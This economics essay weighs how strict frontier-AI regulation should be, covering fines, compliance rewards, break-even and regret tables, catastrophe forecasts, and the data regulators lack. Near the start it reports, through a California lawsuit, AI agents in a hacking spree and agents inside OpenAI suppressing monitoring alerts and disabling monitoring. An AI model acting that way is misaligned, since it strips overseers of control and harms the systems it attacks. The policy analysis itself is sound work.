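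California wants OpenAI to pay $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so the total penalty depends on how a court counts violations. It would take 400 violations to match one maximum fine under SB 53 and 400,000 to reach $1 billion. The state also wants a judge to order better monitoring and secure testing, and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state objects to. Taking away the profit is enough to deter a violation only if detection is certain.

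CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, which would make violations harder to detect. The suit also draws on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may publish less if they conclude that disclosure invites a lawsuit, which is the problem Arlen described.

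### Rewards alongside penalties

A reward for complying helps where fines are capped. In the example above, a safety measure costs $100 million, and the expected penalty for skipping it is $12 million if the EU imposes a tenth of its maximum fine, so a reward of $88 million would make up the difference. If the developer gets the money first and loses it only when caught violating, then at 10 percent detection the reward adds just $8.8 million to the incentive. The reward has its full effect only if the government pays after checking that the developer complied, and a regulator able to check that well could have made the fine effective too.

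*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research, a discount for customers who buy certified systems, priority in government contracts, and prizes. Developers already have plenty of money, so the credit is meant to steer their additional spending toward safety research. It is modeled on a US tax credit that drew drug companies to rare diseases. Arbel also argues that rewards can pass in a political climate that blocks mandates, and that they build a safety culture that would persist when nobody is checking.

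Arbel accepts the objection that companies could relabel ordinary work on capabilities as safety research, but thinks an elaborate scheme to do this wouldn't be worth the trouble. However, companies could simply describe work that serves both purposes as safety work. Arbel also notes that workplaces in a voluntary US safety program have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. This is weaker evidence for the effect of prestige than it looks, because workplaces with good records are the ones most likely to join.

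*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different reward. Developers could choose to be certified by a government-approved private body, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection costs the government nothing, but it is worth most to developers whose models are most likely to be misused, so a lenient certifier would attract those developers. The protection would also remove the threat of paying for harms a company can afford, which is the part of liability that works best.

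A country with a small market, such as the UK, has a particular reason to combine rewards with penalties, because a developer that finds the fines too threatening can stop selling there. Access to public contracts, tax relief for exceeding the minimum and easier entry to other markets would all give it a reason to stay. The UK could also cap fines at the estimated cost of training the company's largest model. The cap for a $1 billion model would then be $1 billion, as the example requires, whether the developer was a specialist AI firm or a conglomerate. This cap would be far too low for small biological models, which are cheap to train but potentially dangerous.

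Another option is to audit firms with clean records less often, as in Harrington's scheme, but this also rewards firms that hide violations well. Personal liability would reach executives whom a company's fine doesn't, but it gives them the same reason Buell described to avoid finding out about problems.

### Why these cases don't give a response curve

To estimate how strictness affects safety effort, a researcher needs developers under clearly stricter and looser standards, and a comparable measure of what each developer did. The American state laws vary little, since their fines are nearly the same, they copy duties from one another, and they cover the same few companies. If a developer becomes more careful in 2027, it could be responding to the New York or Illinois law, EU rules, the California lawsuit or the events of July 2026.

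The effect of the frameworks is also hard to measure because each developer writes its own. More careful companies may adopt stricter rules, so strict rules would be associated with safe conduct even if they had no effect. Anthropic's change of policy shows that a developer's standard can also change in response to the same competition that affects safety.

The coming data will help only a little. California must publish yearly reports on critical incidents and whistleblower complaints from 2027, and New York must report on incidents from 2028. Both states will publish only anonymous totals, so researchers won't be able to match an incident to a developer or its framework. Illinois's audits will at least produce a published summary for each company every year, but whether the summaries are detailed enough to compare depends on how much a "high-level summary" has to include.

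## Putting numbers into the models

Developers' conduct so far doesn't reveal a response curve, so a regulator deciding how strict to be has to calibrate the models one input at a time. This means setting each input to a value drawn from data, so that the model's output describes a real quantity. The formula for the best precaution uses the first four inputs in the table. The compliance condition uses the cost, the detection probability and the penalty. The last input can change the results of both.

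| Input | Best available kind of evidence | Its weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm | Forecasts by experts, and counts of smaller incidents | Nobody can score the forecasts, and small incidents may not predict large ones |
| Size of harm | What people pay to avoid small risks of death | It may not apply to mass death or extinction |
| Share of risk that a standard removes | Inspection experiments in other industries, and scenarios for AI | The experiments concern ordinary accidents, and the scenarios rest on judgement |
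| Compliance cost | Forecasts of staff hours and wages | They leave out most of the cost of delay |
| Detection probability | Random inspections in other industries | Nobody has run an equivalent for frontier developers |
| Penalty | Maximum fines in the law | Actual fines are usually lower, and the law doesn't list lost sales or trust |
| Response of managers and rivals | Laboratory experiments, case histories and game theory | Theorists disagree even about the direction |

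### A break-even test

A break-even test works out how large a benefit must be to cover a known cost. It works well for car airbags, the example in Platypus Economics' *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*. US law has required airbags since the 1990s, and they add several hundred dollars to the price of a car. If they add $500 and a life is worth $10 million, they pay for themselves when they cut the chance that somebody dies in the car by at least 1 in 20,000. Researchers can use crash records to check whether airbags reduce the risk by that much.

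For AI, suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and removes 10 percent of the risk of a catastrophe. It breaks even if the expected harm without it is $10 billion a year. This is the yearly benefit for a range of inputs:

| Yearly probability of harm | Harm of $100bn | Harm of $1tn | Harm of $10tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1m | $10m | $100m |
| 0.1% | $10m | $100m | $1bn |
| 1% | $100m | $1bn | $10bn |

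The rule passes easily in one cell, breaks even in two and fails in six. The count means little, because whoever makes the table chooses the rows and columns.

Averaging over the ranges doesn't settle whether the rule passes either, because uncertainty about the values can reasonably be described in more than one way. If every probability between 0.01 and 1 percent is equally likely, and every harm between $100 billion and $10 trillion, the average benefit is about $2.5 billion and the rule passes. If each tenfold step is equally likely instead, so that a probability between 0.01 and 0.1 percent is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1 percent, the average benefit is about $460 million and the rule fails.

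The largest harm in the table equals a million deaths at $10 million each, so the table leaves out the disasters that worry people most. For extinction, models disagree enormously about how much risk is worth taking. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), transformative AI is worth having only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the main danger is an AI that people can't correct, and extinction might follow 50 years later, the limit rises to a 1.2 percent chance that the AI is like that. Charles Jones's simplest model accepted a risk of one in three, more than 100 times the lower limit. (Jones is now on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics discloses, but he wrote his papers on the subject before the move.)

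*The Economics of p(doom)* also estimates what a planner would pay to eliminate the risk. Even at the low risk that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accepts, the planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year. This is compatible with Jones's result that the best safety spending is zero in a third of his simulations, because Jones calculates the value of spending that may barely reduce the risk. His calculation is closer to the case of a safety standard, which may also fall far short of eliminating the risk.

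The 10 percent in the break-even test also depends on how people respond to the rule. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models users who choose between AI services that society can monitor and ones it can't, based on their relative cost. Raising the cost of one type can steer users as intended, have little effect, or make uncontrolled proliferation worse. Suppose the rule makes monitored services 10 percent less dangerous but more expensive, and unmonitored services are three times as dangerous as monitored ones were before the rule. If more than about 5 percent of users switch to unmonitored services, total risk rises. A larger probability or size of harm then makes the rule look worse, but the break-even table would count it in the rule's favor.

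### Where the probabilities come from

Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe usually come from asking people, and the published ones are for different events. The AI Futures Project gives 75 percent for a full-speed, 18-month takeoff, a period when AI speeds up its own development. Gan notes that Greenblatt gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Gan's lower case is 25 percent, which the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The median expert in the survey that Acemoglu and Lensman used put existential risk at about 10 percent, and LeCun's estimate is at the very bottom of the range.

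If the risk in Samotsvety's forecast were spread evenly over the 78 years, it would be about 0.37 percent a year, and the rule in the break-even test would pay for itself if the harm were at least $2.7 trillion. The 75 percent forecast is equivalent to about 60 percent a year once a takeoff has begun, and at that rate a harm of $17 billion would be enough. A regulator therefore has to judge whether a takeoff is under way to know which forecast applies.

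Researchers normally check forecasters by comparing many forecasts with what happened. If a forecaster gives 10 percent to each of 100 events, about ten of them should happen. Nobody can do this for a catastrophe that happens at most once. A long period without one would also be weak evidence about the forecasts, just as it would be about whether a standard works. Someone who began by thinking annual forecasts of 0.37 and 0.01 percent equally likely to be right would be only 51 percent confident in the lower one after a decade without a catastrophe.

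Researchers could score the same people on shorter-term questions, such as how many serious AI incidents will occur next year. That would show who is careless with probabilities, but skill at predicting common events might not carry over to unprecedented ones. Experts' views may also reflect who becomes an expert, since people who worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers and less likely to build it.

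The forecasts for 2100 are also hard to use in a cost-benefit analysis. They already include the forecasters' guesses about which safety rules governments will adopt, but the formula needs the risk without the rule. If the forecasters expected strict rules, a regulator who used the 25 percent would underestimate the benefit. Greenblatt's figure avoids this problem by assuming almost no safety effort, but that situation may never arise.

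The starting probability also affects the share of risk that a rule seems to remove. In the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. When Gan starts from 25 percent instead, the same rule cuts it to 10 percent. The rule removes about 47 percent of the risk in the first case and 60 percent in the second, although Gan assumes it works equally well in both.

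This is because Gan holds constant the proportional cut in cumulative hazard, the total danger that builds up over the period. A cumulative hazard of h gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−h), so a 75 percent risk corresponds to a hazard of 1.39 and a 40 percent risk to 0.51, a cut of 63 percent. The same cut takes the hazard behind a 25 percent risk from 0.29 to 0.11, which gives a risk of about 10 percent. A regulator applying an estimate of a rule's effect to a new situation should therefore carry over the proportional cut in hazard. The 40 percent is a judgement, though, and no one has observed such a regime.

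In Gan's study of computing power, changing the starting probability changes the level of risk much more than it changes the comparisons between policies. Uncertainty about that probability may therefore matter more for deciding whether to regulate than for choosing between two policy designs of equal cost.

### Data that would narrow the range

Economists say data identify an input if different values of the input would produce visibly different data. For example, the number of violations a regulator has caught doesn't identify how many occurred.

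**Staggered start dates** would let researchers measure how firms respond to a rule. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for a second group of systems now start in August 2028 (Bauer 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). For eight months, only the first group will be under the rules. If failures on an independent test fell from 8 to 5 percent in the first group and from 8 to 7 percent in the second, the estimated effect would be two percentage points, because the first group's failure rate would probably have fallen by one point without the rules.

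The estimate is too low if firms in the second group prepare early, and it can be too high or too low if the two groups were already changing differently. Because both groups eventually face similar rules, it measures the effect of having rules at all. Estimating the effect of stricter rules would require different standards in different places. Even comparing places where the law starts at different times is difficult for frontier developers, since a company usually sells the same model everywhere and has no reason to make it less safe where the law starts later.

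**Incident reports** would show the probability and size of smaller harms if researchers knew what share of incidents firms report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes shared incident reporting and agreed risk thresholds among the directions that recur across its research areas, so both are still partly research problems. Extrapolating from small incidents to a catastrophe is much less reliable. Suppose there are 100 incidents a year that each cause $1 million of damage. If every tenfold increase in damage makes incidents ten times rarer, a $1 trillion incident has a yearly probability of 0.01 percent. If it makes them only five times rarer, the probability is 0.64 percent. This small change in the assumption moves the probability across most of the range in the break-even table, and the method fails if a catastrophe has different causes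 from ordinary incidents.

**Random audits** would let regulators estimate the detection probability and the share of incidents that firms report. If auditors check 50 of 500 safety claims at random and find five false, there are probably about 50 false claims in total. If ordinary enforcement caught ten of them, the detection probability is about 20 percent. If firms hid some violations from the auditors, the true number would be higher and the detection probability lower.

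Auditors would also have to measure how well human overseers catch an AI system's mistakes, instead of relying on paperwork. The EU's AI Act requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, points out that a regulator can see whether a firm assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether that person would notice a mistake. In a study he cites, 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and 45.5 percent of the errors they made with AI assistance came from trusting the AI too much. An auditor could plant known errors in a system's output and count how many the overseers catch.

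**Confidential cost records** would show how much compliance costs and how that differs between firms. Developers could give a statistics agency the hours they spend on each requirement and the dates when a model was ready and when they released it. Modelers need this information to work out which firms are close to giving up on a standard. Firms have a reason to exaggerate if the regulator will use the records to decide whether to relax the rule, so the agency would need to check what they report against payroll and computing records. Even honest records can't show how much a developer would have earned from an earlier release, so outsiders would have to estimate that.

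Putting numbers into these models requires an institution that collects the data and lets researchers see them. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the US government's testing center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticizes a federal process for judging which models have dangerous cyber capabilities for being voluntary and using classified benchmarks. Classifying the benchmarks keeps attackers from learning what the government can detect, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible.

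These sources would reveal little about foreign rivals. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) that have a deal to hold back, but neither can directly see whether the other is complying. Fear of a shared catastrophe deters some cheating, but deterring a state that wants to reach AGI first requires detection. Detection depends on domestic records such as computing registries, licenses, audits and incident reports, because a state that can't monitor its own AI industry can't prove that it is keeping its word. The threat of punishment also weakens as the race seems to near its end, since less time is left to punish cheating. A regulator therefore can't treat rivals' response as a fixed number, because it depends partly on how well the regulator keeps records and partly on how close the race seems to its end.

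### Deciding with less precision

Some methods don't need a single value for each input. Break-even analysis is the simplest, because it only requires working out what someone would have to believe to support a rule. The 2026 study *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applies it to public research spending. According to a Dutch-language discussion page from Society Speaks, *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the researchers examined whether a major national investment would be worthwhile across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) uses four scenarios to explore how different costs from AI accidents would change AI's net benefits for a country and for the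 world.

Mapping scenarios is more honest than picking one probability, but people who disagree about the probability will still disagree about which scenario applies. Research spending is also easier to model than a safety standard, because a government can spend the money directly, so the model works without estimates of detection, penalties or evasion.

A break-even test can also approve a rule that is too strict. Suppose a stricter version of the $1 billion rule costs $3 billion and removes 12 percent of the risk. With an expected harm of $50 billion a year, it prevents $6 billion of harm and passes. But the original rule is better, because it costs $2 billion less and prevents only $1 billion less harm. The regulator has to test each step separately, and the step from 10 to 12 percent breaks even only if the expected harm is $100 billion a year.

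Robust choice means looking for a rule that does acceptably well whichever assumptions turn out to be true. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares fixed rules across ten versions of how safety research might work. A minimum share of computing power for safety lowers the probability of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points, and a pause combined with safety work lowers it by 21 to 68. Both rules help in every version, but by widely varying amounts. A regulator worried about the worst case would slightly prefer the pause, because its smallest reduction is larger. Rules that move computing power into safety research early lower risk most consistently. The comparison assumes that a regulator can tell safety research from capability research, which the paper acknowledges is hard.

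A common way of making a robust choice is to minimize regret, the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost. The table adds compliance costs to the harm that remains under two rules and under none:

| Expected yearly harm without a rule | No rule | Modest rule ($1bn, removes 10%) | Strict rule ($5bn, removes 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $1bn | $1.9bn | $5.7bn |
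| $10bn | $10bn | $10bn | $12bn |
| $100bn | $100bn | $91bn | $75bn |
| Largest regret | $25bn | $16bn | $4.7bn |

The strict rule has the smallest maximum regret, so a robust planner chooses it without knowing the probability of any row. If the planner deletes the $100 billion row as far-fetched, the maximum regret is zero with no rule and still $4.7 billion with the strict rule, so the planner chooses no rule. The planner therefore still has to judge which outcomes are plausible enough to include in the table.

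The benefits of AI that regulation delays matter too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes the legal scholar John McGinnis, who sees an "overwhelming case against" current regulation of AI for existential risks because it would hold back extraordinary benefits. If the strict rule also delayed benefits worth $12 billion a year, the modest rule would have the smallest maximum regret, at $4 billion. Cass Sunstein, whose work critics of precaution often cite, accepts a large margin of safety when a risk is potentially catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability, but he wants regulators to find the cheapest way to achieve it. Regulators then don't have to put a price on catastrophe, but somebody still has to decide how large the margin should be.

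A more modest approach is to adopt only rules that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) distinguishes rules that restrict how developers release models, which need careful cost-benefit analysis, from duties such as registering a large model with the government, which have little downside. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any intervention to cost little or bring clear benefits even if the automation of AI research and its risks prove unlikely, and to avoid putting more cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage. This is a sensible start, and registration and reporting would supply some of the missing data. But the test rules out expensive precautions that are worthwhile only if the danger is real.

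Standards that tighten when a trigger is met try to deal with this by preparing the expensive measures in advance. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If developers cross one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. For audits, Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend the lowest assurance level for all frontier AI and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced, with these thresholds updated as evidence comes in.

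Triggers depend on accurate measurement. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly estimates three kinds of risk and adjusts regulation to keep each within a budget. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if the estimated chances of exceeding a budget are accurate, which the paper says is "not automatic in real deployments". Suppose a regulator wants at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding any budget in a year and divides this equally among the three risks and 12 months. Each risk is then allowed about a 0.14 percent chance a month. Confirming from experience, with 95 percent confidence, that the true rate is that low would take about 2,200 months without a violation, which six developers would need 30 years to accumulate.

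Delay between the measurement and the response adds to the difficulty. Fist and colleagues say that AI's capabilities in cybersecurity are doubling every five months. At that rate, if a regulator needs ten months to confirm a result and bring the stricter rule into force, capabilities will have quadrupled by then, so the regulator has to set the trigger at a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. A trigger that low imposes the costs of the strict rule earlier, and sometimes for a danger that never arrives.
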